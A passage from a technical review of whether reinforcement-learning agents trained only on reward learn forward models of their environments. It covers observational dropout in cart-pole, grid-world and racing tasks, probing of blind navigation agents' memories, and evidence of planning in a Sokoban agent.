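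A real pole can hold a steady lean only if the cart keeps accelerating beneath it. For a lean of 5 degrees, the cart would have to gain about 0.86 metres per second every second and travel nearly 11 metres in five seconds. The engineer's wrong model of the balancing pole could not have the wrong balance point, because in the equation x″ = ax + bu, an upright pole with no push on the cart stays upright whatever the value of a. A general network has no such rule built in and would have to learn where the balance point is.

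Freeman and colleagues argue that training for reward put little pressure on the model to learn how the pole behaves near upright. Once the pole is nearly upright and moving slowly, keeping it there is easy, and occasional observations are enough to correct the policy's estimate of where the pole is. Swinging the pole up and then slowing it down is much harder, and the policy depends on the model there, so the model mainly learns this part of the task.

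The tilt fits that explanation. The original agent could tolerate a false balance point because real observations kept correcting it. The new policy learned to balance without those corrections, so it was already aiming for the wrong angle by the time it received real observations.

A policy can transfer to a real pole even if its model predicts poorly, as the engineer's gains did, so transfer is limited evidence of accuracy. Swing-up is stronger evidence because the policy has to time its pushes to the pole's swing, which the model must therefore get roughly right. The better models must have captured something about how pushes add and remove energy. Freeman and colleagues call the learned models imperfect forward predictors, which seems fair for the better ones. The result for the accuracy claim is therefore mixed, since reward produced some predictive ability where the task required it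 but left clear errors elsewhere.

### Comparison with a model trained to predict

The first version of the paper did not compare these models with an ordinary predictor. An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, called this omission unacceptable, and Freeman and colleagues supplied the comparison in their reply to the reviews.

They gathered a dataset while a model-free agent learned the task, from its first attempts until it could solve it. They used this dataset to train a network to predict the next observation with ordinary supervised learning. They then trained a new policy inside this predictor and tested it in the real environment, as they had done with the dropout models.

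With 120 hidden units in each network, observational dropout could produce models that outperformed the explicit predictor on this test, a result Freeman and colleagues describe as surprising. The advantage disappeared when they made the predictor ten times wider.

The most likely explanation is that a narrow network can't fit all of the pole's motion well, and training on a prediction loss uses some of its capacity on early attempts in which the pole swung about uselessly. A model trained by reward doesn't have to fit that motion. A network ten times wider can fit both the useful and the useless motion, so leaving some out no longer helps. The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, because the predictor also learned from another agent's experience, which may have contained too few examples of the situations that mattered in the test.

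The equal widths are also somewhat uncertain, because the main text gives the size as 120 units but the appendix describes a world model with 30. According to the appendix, larger hidden layers and extra layers made no meaningful difference to performance, so the discrepancy may not matter much. Observational dropout can produce better models, but it did not do so in every run. The comparison also used the scores of transferred policies rather than the accuracy of next-observation predictions, so it shows that a small reward-trained model can be more useful than a small predictor, not that it is more accurate.

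A task score can also mislead in the other direction. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) examined language-model agents given extra training in predicting their next observation. In two text-based environments, the researchers replaced the correct targets with observations from the same environment that didn't match the action. Agents trained this way predicted 15.3% to 61.6% less accurately than agents trained on correct targets, but they kept much of the improvement over the original model. They considered more possible actions and got stuck in loops less often. Even random rewards increased the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in 64 attempts.

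These were large models that already encoded a great deal about language and the world, so the result may not carry over to a network with a few dozen units. But unlike the cart-pole models trained with most observations withheld, these agents were trained explicitly to predict, and part of the benefit still came from something other than better predictions. An advantage for a prediction-trained cart-pole model would likewise need closer examination before anyone credited it to predictive accuracy.

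After reading the reply, the reviewer who had demanded the baseline wrote that the main open question was whether there was any reason to learn a model this way instead of with a prediction objective. The cart-pole results give a weak reason, which applies only when the network has to be small. Training speed favours the prediction objective. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that evolution strategies could be as much as 1,000 times slower than ordinary gradient training at learning to recognise handwritten digits, a supervised task. Prediction from recorded data is also supervised, so an engineer who only wants a predictor has good reason to train one directly.

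Another reviewer of Freeman and colleagues' paper questioned whether such a model could serve other tasks, since a model shaped by a single reward may capture only what that reward required. The transfer test used a new policy on the same task. A cart-pole model that never learned the balance point properly would be a poor basis for a task that depends on balance. After Freeman and colleagues replied, the reviewer still regarded the work as a preliminary step.

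### Prediction or memory

The reviewer who asked for the baseline also questioned whether the model had to predict at all. If the policy is flexible enough to tell real observations from generated ones, the model's output doesn't have to look like an observation. It can carry any information that helps the policy choose an action, and the two networks together amount to an ordinary recurrent network with an internal memory.

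In the corridor, such a memory could be a count of presses. Once the camera has shown cell 3, the module outputs 3.1 after one press to the right, 3.2 after two and 3.3 after three. Real cell numbers are whole, so the policy can recognise a decimal as a code for the last cell seen and the number of presses since. It learns to plug in when it receives 3.3, which is the best plan without another look. Yet 3.3 is a poor prediction of the camera's next reading, which would most likely be 5.

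Freeman and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in the published paper and say they usually kept the policies small enough to prevent it. A policy with ten hidden units has little capacity to decode a private message while also controlling the cart. Such a policy can more easily use generated observations that resemble real ones, because the same response works for both.

Even a small network may be able to tell real input from generated input. If the five numbers include both the sine and the cosine of the pole's angle, for example, the squares of those two always add up to 1 in a real observation. A learned model's output may break that rule, and the network might detect large violations.

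The transfer test is better evidence against the memory explanation. A new policy trained inside the counting module would receive numbers such as 3.1 and 3.2 but never a 5, and would learn nothing useful about reaching the dock. New policies trained inside the best cart-pole models did learn to swing up the real pole, so those models' outputs must have resembled real observations in the ways that mattered for the task. This argument doesn't cover the many models that failed the test, even at low peek probabilities. Some of those may have served as memory for their original policies.

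Each look also overwrites everything the model has stored, which limits what a memory of this kind can do. This matters little in cart-pole, where a real observation gives the full state and makes earlier information unnecessary. Between looks, though, the model can still use any code the policy can read. Freeman and colleagues point to a case where this seems to have happened. They could not interpret the outputs of a fully connected model in a grid world, although the policy trained with it did fairly well.

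## Training with most observations withheld: the grid world and the racing car

The model that nobody could interpret was trained on a small game in which an agent collects apples and avoids fires. Freeman and colleagues scattered 30 apples and 30 fires at random over a walled 12-by-12 grid. At each step the agent moves one cell up, down, left or right, or stays put. It earns 1 point per step and 6 for each apple it reaches, and loses 8 for each fire. It sees only the 5-by-5 patch of cells around it, encoded as 50 ones and zeros, 25 for apples and 25 for fires. The researchers again used observational dropout, so the model had to generate a patch whenever the real one was withheld.

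They also applied the method to a racing car that the agent steers from pictures of the track. In both the grid world and the racing task, unlike the pole task, the current observation doesn't contain everything that determines the next one.

### What a perfect predictor would do

Neither the policy nor the model in the grid world has a memory, so the best possible predictor is easy to describe. When the agent moves right, everything in its view shifts one cell to the left, the leftmost column disappears, and a new column of five cells appears on the right. The best predictor copies the other 20 cells and fills the new column according to how likely an apple or a fire is in each cell. Freeman and colleagues rounded each output to 0 or 1, so their models had to output a single prediction. For a new cell, that should usually be "empty", since most cells hold no apple and most hold no fire.

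The one exception to the shift is that an apple disappears when the agent leaves its cell, so the predictor must also delete that apple.

Each move replaces a fifth of the agent's view. After five moves in one direction without an observation, nothing the agent last saw is still in view, so even a perfect predictor can only guess at what is there.

### Two networks for the same job

Freeman and colleagues tried two designs for the model. The convolutional one applies the same small rule to all 25 cells, for both apples and fires, so it has only 1,201 parameters. The rule takes ten numbers describing the cell, its four neighbours and the action, passes them through 100 hidden units, and outputs whether the cell will be occupied at the next step. The fully connected design takes in the whole view and the action at once. It has separate connections for every output, and 10,650 parameters in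 total.

To handle a move to the right, the convolutional model has to learn only one rule, which is to copy the right-hand neighbour. The fully connected model has to learn 40 separate copying rules, one for each apple and fire entry that stays in view, and another 40 for each of the other directions. A model's inductive bias is the set of assumptions built into its design before training. The convolutional model's bias is that the world works the same way everywhere, which is nearly true of this game.

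The convolutional models apply the same rule to every cell, so they can't single out the one the agent has just left. As a result, many of them kept predicting an apple there after the agent had eaten it. The fully connected design doesn't have this limit, and Freeman and colleagues note that training it on a prediction loss could bring it closer to the perfect predictor.

It did worse when trained by reward. Random movement scores about 0 on the researchers' scale, and an agent that meets apples two to three times as often as fires scores about 2. Agents trained in a version of the game with no fires score 3. The convolutional models reliably did better than the fully connected ones over a hundred policies and a thousand episodes, though Freeman and colleagues also write that the fully connected models almost matched them. The NeurIPS reviewer who had asked for the cart-pole baseline saw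 no significant difference in the submitted version, and objected that enough data would erase any effect of inductive bias.

The reviewer also asked how much data the agents had. They trained on 128,000 episodes of 10 to 100 steps (eight candidates playing four episodes each for 4,000 generations), compared with about 61 million episodes for the swing-up pole. The comparison therefore tests which design finds a usable model sooner from a sparse signal, and doesn't show what either would eventually learn.

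### Accurate in two directions out of four

Freeman and colleagues tested what the models had learned by making 1,000 random moves in each direction and correlating the model's output with the true next view, cell by cell. In a typical convolutional model, trained at a peek probability of 75%, the output followed the true view reliably for moves down and to the right, but not for moves up and to the left. Even for moves down and to the right, the correlation was weakest at the newly revealed edge, as it would be for a perfect predictor.

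Freeman and colleagues say that the model only had to be right about two directions, down and right, and the rules of the game may explain why. Apples and fires are placed at random, so a route down and to the right meets as many apples as any other, and a policy that favours those moves seldom needs correct predictions for the others. Moving only down and right would take the agent into a corner within 22 moves, so in a long episode it probably has to move up or left at some point. But at a peek probability of 75%, the agent gets a real observation after three moves in four. An upward move therefore leads to a wrong view only about one time in four, and the wrong view usually lasts a single step.

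So a model can be accurate for one action and inaccurate for another. This model would seem mediocre if all four directions counted equally, but it might seem good if only the moves its policy preferred counted, and reward depends on those moves.

### The model nobody could read

The same maps showed no recognisable pattern for the fully connected models, although the policies trained with these models played fairly well. The policies may have been using the model as a memory. The grid-world policy, with two hidden layers and about 8,500 parameters, had far more capacity to learn an encoding of its own than the cart-pole swing-up policy, which had about 70 parameters.

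A correlation map of this kind shows only whether each output cell resembles the same cell in the true view. Suppose a model always produced the correct next view with its cells shuffled in a fixed order. The map would look like noise, but the policy could learn to undo the shuffle, and a probe could recover every apple. Alternatively, the output might contain nothing useful, and the policy might have learned to make a cautious move whenever it received such output. The accuracy claim is false in both cases. The recovery claim could still hold for the shuffled model, but the correlation maps can't distinguish that model from one with useless output.

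There is good evidence that an agent can cope with missing information without learning any dynamics in its memory. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) hid either the positions or the velocities from agents that control simulated bodies. They gave some agents an ordinary trainable memory. In the others, they randomly initialized the memory's recurrent units, froze them and trained only the layers around them. Averaged over seven settings, one type of frozen memory scored 772.9, against 842.8 for its trained version, and another scored 791.8, against 831.9.

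A frozen random network can't have learned how a body moves, but it retains a mixture of its recent inputs. The trained layers can extract what they need from that mixture, such as a speed from successive positions. The grid-world model is a more restricted memory because each real observation overwrites it. Still, given this result, we can't safely infer from a good score that the part in the middle has learned to predict.

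*Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such a memory might not resemble the world at all. It argues that a recurrent policy needs to carry only the value gradient, the quantity on which the best action depends. The value gradient measures how much the expected reward would change if each part of the state changed slightly. In the paper's experiment, a stabilisation task, reward alone did not reliably train policies to carry this quantity, and most hidden states held no more of it than a linear formula could already get from the state. Nearly all held more once the researchers added a training loss for it.

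### Driving from a compressed picture

In the racing game, the agent drives round a randomly generated track by controlling the steering, accelerator and brake. Freeman and colleagues reduced each picture of the game to 16 numbers, called z, and gave the policy z as its observation instead of the raw picture. To do this they used a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a picture into a few numbers and then rebuild the picture from them.

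The world model was a small network with ten hidden units. It took in the last z, real or generated, together with the action, and it output a change:

Δz = M(z, a)

The model outputs Δz, which is added to the old z to give the next one. An output of zero therefore predicts that the picture will stay the same, which is a fair guess from one frame to the next. This gave the model some predictive accuracy before training, just as the convolutional model was built on the assumption that every cell obeys the same rule.

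An average score above about 800 means the car gets round the track with an occasional mistake. Agents could still drive when 70% of the frames were missing. At that rate, the model generates just over two frames on average between one real frame and the next, so it seldom had to produce a long sequence without a new observation. Comparing these agents with a policy that reuses the last real frame would show how much of the driving depended on what the model had learned.

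The autoencoder can also turn a generated z back into a picture, so the researchers could see what the model was predicting. In a model trained at a peek probability of 10%, the car shifted slightly relative to the road in response to the action, and bends began to appear before the agent reached them. After many frames without a real picture, the model produced a bend that wasn't there, and the error lasted until the next real picture arrived.

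The model mostly left out the car's forward motion unless a bend was in view, real or imagined. This omission is sensible because the view on a straight road changes little from one moment to the next and calls for the same steering. Forward motion matters much more near a bend, where the distance to the bend determines when to turn.

These observations come from looking at decoded pictures, with no accuracy figure. They are still better evidence of prediction than a driving score, because one can compare the generated bend with the real one.

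#### A linear driver on the model's hidden layer

Freeman and colleagues also tested whether the racing model contained anything useful to a different policy. They froze the model and trained a new linear policy, in which each of the three controls was a weighted sum of the values of the model's ten hidden units. They ran five seeds (separate training runs with different random starts) at each peek probability.

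Average scores peaked for models trained at a peek probability of around 40%, and models trained at lower probabilities were more likely to support a score of 800. The best linear drivers scored slightly below the best published results for the game. As with the pole, the most useful models were trained at about the peek probability where the original agents had begun to drive worse.

| Task | How far an observation and an action determine the next observation | Peek probability of the best models |
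|---|---|---|
| Swing-up pole | Completely | 3–5% |
| Racing car | Mostly, but not what lies beyond the visible track | About 40% |
| Grid world | 20 cells out of 25 | About 50% |

The researchers used a different test of "best" in each task, so the numbers are only loosely comparable. The pattern still makes sense, because a model of the pole can in principle fill a gap of any length, while a model of the grid or the track runs out of information after a few steps. Below some peek probability, such a model can't learn anything useful from reward.

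The linear driver measures how useful the model is but gives little evidence of its accuracy. Even random hidden units might have supported decent driving. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Tallec and colleagues that leaving the memory network of a well-known world-model agent untrained changed its performance by only about 1%. In the racing experiment, the models trained at high peek probabilities serve as a rough control, because reward had done little to shape them. Average performance was higher near 40%, which suggests that training did help, though five runs per setting is a small sample.

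### An image code that reward did not shape

The racing agent learned only partly from reward. Its autoencoder had already learned to reconstruct pictures recorded by a randomly driven car. Reconstruction isn't prediction, because the target is the input picture itself and training uses no actions or later frames. The training claim is still false for the world model. But reconstruction had determined which features of the track the 16 numbers would represent, so the world model only had to learn from reward how those numbers change.

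*Deep Innovation Protection* (Risi and Stanley, 2020) removed this help. Its agent had an image compressor, a memory network and a linear controller, none with a loss of its own. A genetic algorithm made random changes to the parameters and kept the agents that earned more reward. It also partly protected agents whose compressor or memory had just changed, to give the controller time to adapt.

With every frame visible, the agent scored 905 on the same racing game, so an agent can learn to drive without a representation trained by reconstruction. In a harder task, dodging fireballs in the 3D game Doom, it survived for 824 steps on average, more than the 750 required to solve the task. Results varied widely from one game to another.

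Risi and Stanley conclude that their agents learned to predict events that mattered for survival. Their main evidence is that the memory network's activity moved far from its average when the agent stood in the path of an approaching fireball, not whenever a fireball was present. That activity carries information about what is going to happen, but a detector for fireballs heading straight at the agent would behave the same way. The memory network had an output meant for the next image code, but the controller received only the network's hidden values, so selection never acted on that output. The experiment shows that reward can train all the parts of a world-model agent together, but it is weak evidence that any of them became a forward predictor.

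### Driving the track backwards

The NeurIPS reviewer who doubted that a reward-trained model could serve other tasks gave the example of a racing-car agent that is trained to drive the track forwards and then asked to drive backwards. The reviewer wrote that a model trained to predict the next state from the current one could presumably cope, but that the model in Freeman and colleagues' experiments was tied to its original task. The reviewer wanted a thorough experiment on unseen tasks.

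According to another reviewer, Freeman and colleagues discussed in their reply how generalisation in their experiments depends on the task, and so they conceded much of the point. The published paper tests new policies on the old tasks and does not include driving backwards.

In the grid world, the problem would arise if all the apples were placed in the upper left. The model that is reliable only for moves down and right would then be nearly useless to a new policy that gets few observations, while the rule of shifting the view would work as well as before. A model trained to predict can also have gaps, and one that learned only from recordings of forward driving may be poor at reversing. But these gaps come from the data, and an engineer can fill them by collecting more, without deciding in advance what the model is for.

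Freeman and colleagues see a possible benefit in the same property. They speculate that models could be much simpler if they covered only the important part of the world, and that policies might then need less training. Their experiments don't measure this benefit. If it exists, a designer would have to give up reuse to get it, which could be worthwhile for a robot that will only ever do one job.

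An older theorem helps to explain why a single task leaves so many gaps. *Delayed Feedback Control Requires an Internal Forward Model* (2009) concerns a controller that receives the state of a deterministic system only after a delay D. Under certain assumptions, if the controller succeeds, there must be a function F such that

present state = F(controller's internal state, state observed D ago)

The proof is by contradiction. If no such function existed, the controller could have the same internal state and the same delayed observation on two occasions when the system was in different states. Given the same new task, it would issue the same command both times. The theorem assumes that no two states of the system are ones where the same commands would always work, so the controller would have to fail on one of the two occasions.

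In the apple game that assumption is badly wrong, since many different views call for the same step to the right. It also fails for a car on a straight road, which calls for the same action at every position along the straight. A driver who might have to stop at a given point would need to tell those positions apart. Even where the theorem applies, an outside observer could compute F, but the controller need not contain a part that outputs the present state.

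### Later experiments with missing observations

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tests more directly whether an agent learns from reward to keep track of what it can't see. It uses hidden automata, simple machines that update their state with each symbol they receive. One of them records whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The agent chooses the symbol at about half the steps, and the symbol is random at the others. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and it earns a reward only if the machine ends in a winning state.

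The symbols are random, so a forward predictor of observations would be of little use here. But the agent has to work out the current state from the previous state and the latest symbol, which is a forward step in the hidden state. Allchin trained probes to read the state from the network. A network of the same type, trained directly to name the state, was right every time, so any failure was due to learning from reward.

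The results depended heavily on the training method and the task. Agents trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, earned 96% of the best possible reward on a three-state counter, and the probe beat a constant guess by 34 percentage points out of a possible 60 or so. Agents trained with a weaker method on the odd-or-even task did no better than random play, even after five times the usual training, and the probe detected almost nothing.

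Allchin then tested 103 new machines in which no symbol ever sends two different states to the same one, so an agent that loses track of the state can't recover it from later symbols. Agents failed the probe test on 86 of these machines, and most of the agents that failed also earned little reward. Reward alone often failed to teach state-tracking, but agents that earned high reward had usually learned it.

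One of Allchin's comparisons isolates the effect of adding a prediction loss. On a five-state counter, the agent received an extra signal that revealed the state one time in ten and was otherwise noise. Trained on reward alone, it earned 90% of the best possible reward, and the probe beat a constant guess by 38 points. Adding a loss for predicting the signal raised these figures to 93% and 47 points. The benefit was larger on sequences longer than any in training, where reward rose from 61% to 80% of the best possible. This resembles the objection about driving backwards, because the agent trained on reward alone did nearly as well at what it had practised but clearly worse on the longer sequences.

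Long blackouts are a less informative test of prediction than they seem. Ale (2025), in *A Geometric Theory of Cognition for Machine Intelligence*, trained PPO agents to control a simulated four-legged walker while hiding some of its observations, then blinded them for up to 500 steps. Agents with a recurrent memory performed almost as well as before, and a linear formula could forecast their internal states well ahead. But an agent with no memory kept about 80% of its normal return, so walking blind evidently doesn't require much prediction. A predictable internal state is also weak evidence of prediction, since a state that never changed would be perfectly predictable.

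Withholding observations also helps models that do train on a prediction loss. Islam and Huber (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability*, masked random parts of each picture while training a model to predict its own compressed states. Planning with the model worked better on three of four control tasks and about the same on the fourth, a swing-up pole. A balanced mix of visible and hidden pixels worked better than heavier or lighter masking. Their explanation, similar to the one for the cart-pole models, is that the part of the model that predicts gets little training when the current picture contains all the information the model needs. The benefit of hiding observations therefore doesn't depend entirely on whether the objective is reward or prediction.

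The closest successors are language-model agents. In *EnvACE* (2026), an agent calls a software tool, writes the response it expects from the environment, and continues from that response. Training uses no external environment, which corresponds to a peek probability of zero, and task success is the reward for both acting and writing the responses. The method improved policy learning across model sizes. This does not show that the written responses were accurate, because language-model agents in an earlier experiment also improved when their prediction targets were wrong.

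*Tool-to-Self* (2026) does measure accuracy. Its agent answers questions about images using visual tools, and training gradually replaces the tools' real outputs with ones the agent generates. The fidelity of the generated outputs rose to 0.783 while their number grew 14-fold, and answers kept improving after step 500, when the agent no longer received real outputs. But the training also includes a loss for matching the real outputs, so the accuracy can't be attributed to reward alone.

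## What has been found inside agents trained by reward alone

Observational dropout gives an agent a separate module for its world model, so researchers know which output to compare with the real observation. Most agents that learn from reward have no such module. Any world model such an agent has formed lies somewhere in the activations of a network whose only outputs are actions and perhaps an estimate of future reward, so researchers have to find the model before they can test whether it predicts.

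### What a probe can show

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some quantity from an agent's activations. Researchers run the trained agent, record its activations and the quantity's true value at every step, and fit the probe to these pairs without changing the agent. They then test the probe on new episodes. A high score means the activations carry information about the quantity in a form that a small classifier can extract.

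That information may come straight from the input. Li and colleagues therefore suggest also probing a network with random parameters. If a probe recovers the quantity just as well from the random network, training has contributed little. This comparison matters especially for agents with memory. A theorem by Floris Takens, which Li and colleagues cite, implies that a long enough series of a single measurement usually determines the full state of a smoothly changing system. A memory that only stored recent inputs could therefore contain the whole state.

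The probe can also supply knowledge that the agent lacks. Suppose the robot in the dark stores only the number of times it has pressed right since it last saw cell 3. A researcher trains a small network as a probe to estimate from this count the probability that the robot is at the dock. The probe learns to output 0 after one press, 81% after two and 97% after three. Those figures depend on how slippery the floor is, which the probe learned from the researcher's data because the count doesn't contain that information.

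Even a quantity that the agent itself has computed may not affect its behaviour. Li and colleagues describe a network whose activations fall into two groups, only one of which feeds the output. The cell number could be decoded perfectly from the other group, yet erasing it there would not change what the robot does. In a large network, some linear combination of activations is also likely to match some simple feature of the world by chance.

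To find out whether a quantity matters, researchers change it and watch the output. For example, Radford and colleagues trained a network in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and one of its units tracked whether a review was positive. The network wrote favourable text when they fixed the unit at one and unfavourable text when they fixed it at zero. The unit affects the output, though it doesn't determine which character comes next.

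A successful intervention is still not enough to establish the accuracy claim, because an agent can use a record of its current cell without computing which cell comes next.

### Crossing a house without sight

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) trained agents to navigate simulated copies of real houses. At the start of an episode, the agent receives the target's coordinates, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west. At each step it can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It senses only its exact position and heading relative to where it started. It has no camera or sense of touch.

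The agent was a general-purpose recurrent network with no built-in map. It trained for about two billion steps in 483 scanned environments using DD-PPO, a version of the policy-gradient method PPO that runs on many processors at once. Its reward at each step was the reduction in walking distance to the target, minus a small time penalty. It received a further 2.5 for stopping at the target.

The agent was not explicitly trained to build a map or predict its next reading. But its rewards were much more informative than a single reward for arriving. The simulator measured walking distance along the shortest route around the walls, so every reward depended on the layout of the house. However, the agent never received the reward as an input, and the test houses were new to it, so it could learn their layout only by moving around.

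Wijmans and colleagues tested the agent on 1,008 trips in 18 unseen houses. They measured path efficiency by dividing the length of the shortest route by the length of the agent's route, and counted failed trips as zero.

| Agent | Trips completed | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Bug algorithm, told which way to turn | 100% | 46.0% |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% |

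The Bug algorithm heads straight for the target until it hits a wall, then follows the wall until it reaches the other side. Its hardest decision is whether to go left or right, and in this comparison it was always given the better direction. The blind agent still took shorter routes on average. The agent with a camera, which had trained on a larger collection of houses, was far more efficient than the blind agent but reached the target about as often.

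Without any memory, the blind agent almost never succeeded. Its sensor gives its own position and it always has the target's coordinates, so its memory must provide information about what lies between them. When the researchers rebuilt the memory from only the most recent observations, performance improved as they included more steps, up to about 1,000, during which the agent travels 89 metres on average. The exact number is uncertain because the agent had not trained with a shortened memory. Agents trained with one performed better at a given length, but even with 256 steps, the longest the researchers could feasibly train, they performed worse than an agent with unlimited memory.

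#### An agent that memorised one house

A control experiment shows how much the ability to navigate new houses depends on training in a variety of them. Wijmans and colleagues trained the same kind of network separately in each of three houses, using coordinates that stayed the same in every episode. The agents learned almost perfectly direct routes, with an average efficiency of 99%, but never succeeded in a new house.

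An agent trained in a single house can store its routes in its parameters during training, so it doesn't need to build a map as it walks. The main agent could not do this, because its coordinates started afresh in each episode and it couldn't see which house it was in. It learned to follow walls instead, which the single-house agents didn't do. The same network and the same kind of reward produced two different solutions, and only the main agent's solution required it to learn about its surroundings during an episode.

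#### Detecting collisions

A blind agent that follows walls needs some way to detect collisions. Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict from the agent's memory whether its last action had caused a collision. The probe was right 98% of the time in houses it had not trained on, and a version that used only ten of the 3,072 memory values was right 96% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, although always guessing "no collision" would do better if collisions were rare.

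The current position reading can't reveal a collision by itself. The network has to compare it with the earlier position and the chosen action, so the probe has found something the network computed. The comparison also requires a little knowledge of the dynamics, because the network needs a standard for how far an unobstructed step should go. But a fixed rule would be enough, such as treating any forward step well short of 25 centimetres as a collision. The network makes this comparison after the step, so the probe doesn't show that the agent expected the wall.

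#### Giving one agent's memory to another

To find out what else the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues let an agent walk to its target and then copied its final memory into a second agent of the same design. The second agent, which had trained with memories of this kind, had to make the same trip from the same starting point. Its path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with the first agent's 62.9%.

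The memory accounts for only part of that difference. Second agents that started with an empty memory were 13 points less efficient, at about 72%. They beat the first agent partly because the comparison excluded trips on which the first agent had failed. The fairer estimate of the memory's value is therefore 13 points, which is still large. Memories from an untrained network led along the same path were no better than empty ones, so the first agent had learned to record something useful.

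The transferred memory was equally helpful for the return journey, which would be surprising if it were just a recording of the first agent's moves. It also let the second agent take shortcuts. In 62% of 216 trips inspected by hand, the first agent made at least one detour that looped back on itself. These detours took 101 steps on average. The second agent cut out many of them and crossed floor that the first agent had never walked on. On trips where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent's path lay 32 centimetres from the first agent's on average, and 55 centimetres on the return journey.

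This is stronger evidence than a probe score because the stored information changed what an agent did. But the agent that took the shortcuts had trained specifically to use finished memories, so the first agent may use the same information less fully while it is still exploring.

#### Floor plans and forgotten detours

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, covering only places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the total area the two plans covered together. The average score was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones.

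Some detail in these plans comes from the network that draws them. When the agent has walked beside one wall, the network often draws a second wall parallel to it, because corridors are common in houses. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's memory is necessary for such guesses but not sufficient. The 20-point difference better measures what navigation training added, since the network could learn the typical shape of houses in both cases.

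An agent with a depth camera gave mixed results. Its plans scored slightly lower than an untrained network's on overlap (40.1% against 42.9%) but higher on a measure that gives equal weight to open and blocked floor (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues suspect that map-building emerges only when the agent has no easier way to succeed. Similarly, Freeman and colleagues found that when they withheld observations, agents that still often saw the real environment had little need for a good model.

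The blind agents' maps were also selective. The researchers trained additional networks to decode an agent's past positions, up to 256 steps back, from its memory. These networks made larger errors for positions on a detour than for the rest of the route. The second agent took shortcuts partly because the first agent's memory had already lost much of the detour.

### Whether a map is a forward predictor

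The houses don't change while the agent is walking, so a map contains much of what a forward predictor needs. A forward step changes the position reading by 25 centimetres in the direction the agent faces, unless something is in the way. This rule is the same in every house, and only the obstacles differ. Someone who knew the rule and had a perfect floor plan could therefore predict the reading after any action.

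A map does not predict readings by itself. The blind agent never outputs a predicted reading, and the floor plans decoded from its memory are too rough to show exactly which steps would hit a wall. The plans are partial evidence for the recovery claim, because outsiders can extract some of what determines the dynamics in a particular house.

Wijmans and colleagues tested whether the memory contains information about the future by training networks to predict from it where the agent would be some number of steps later. Ten steps ahead, the predictions were better than chance. Over long periods, they were no better than chance in absolute terms and worse relative to the distance travelled. Most of the errors came when the agent was about to turn back. An agent trained to arrive quickly would not enter a dead end it already knew about, so its memory can't be expected to contain information about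 when it will turn back.

These networks predicted where the agent's own choices would take it, but a forward predictor has to predict the result of any action, including one the agent would never choose. The networks could have predicted the agent's path well mostly from its tendency to head for the target.

In another experiment, a second agent received the first agent's finished memory but no position readings. It had to track its position from its own actions, allowing for collisions, which requires some form of forward calculation. It often completed trips of up to 5 metres. However, the researchers had trained it for this task, with an added reward for facing the right way. Its success shows that the first agent's memory contains enough information for short trips, but the second agent may have learned the forward calculation during its own training.

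### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that a model-free agent plans ahead in the puzzle game Sokoban. The agent walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The blind agent needs a memory because most of the house is hidden, but the Sokoban agent can see the whole board. Its difficulty is choosing moves that won't cause trouble later. It can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible.

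The agent used an architecture that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for each square of an 8-by-8 board, and the agent updates all of them three times before choosing a move. IMPALA, an actor-critic method, trained the agent's policy together with an estimate of future reward. The agent gained 1 point for each box it pushed onto a target and 10 for finishing, and lost 1 for each box it pushed off a target and 0.01 for each step. It never trained on a loss for predicting the board. After 250 million moves, it solved 97.3% of new levels.

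#### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent planning in Sokoban would store information about its future square by square. They defined two concepts for each square, and each concept has five possible values:

- *Agent approach direction* is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't step there again.
- *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if no such push will happen.

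The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers let it finish each episode before labelling the squares. They then trained linear probes to read the values from the agent's activations. The smallest probe read a square's value from only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board.

Most squares have the value "never", so a probe could be highly accurate by always predicting it. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's predictions of a value that are correct with the share of that value's true cases that the probe finds. They averaged the F1 scores for the five values. The averages below come from their detailed results for the final layer.

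| Concept | Input to the probe | One square | Patch of 3 × 3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | The agent's activations | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Agent approach direction | The raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | The agent's activations | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Box push direction | The raw board | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The board follows fixed rules and the trained agent always takes its top-rated move, so a sufficiently powerful probe could predict the agent's whole future from the starting board by solving the puzzle as the agent would. The result is informative because a linear probe with 160 parameters cannot solve Sokoban, so the agent must have computed most of the answer itself. The agent also stores most of the information about each square in the activations at that square, since adding activations from neighbouring squares improves the scores only a little.

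#### Changing the plan

The next experiment tested whether the agent acts on these values. It used 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one. Left alone, the agent took the short route. The intervention added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and a pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. With these patterns added in the final layer, the agent solved 98.8% of the levels by the long route. With random patterns of similar size, it did so in 27.8%.

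In another 200 levels, a box could take either a short or a long route. The intervention worked 80.6% of the time in the final layer, compared with 4.1% for random patterns. The gap was much smaller in the first layer, where the rates were 56.2% and 31.5%.

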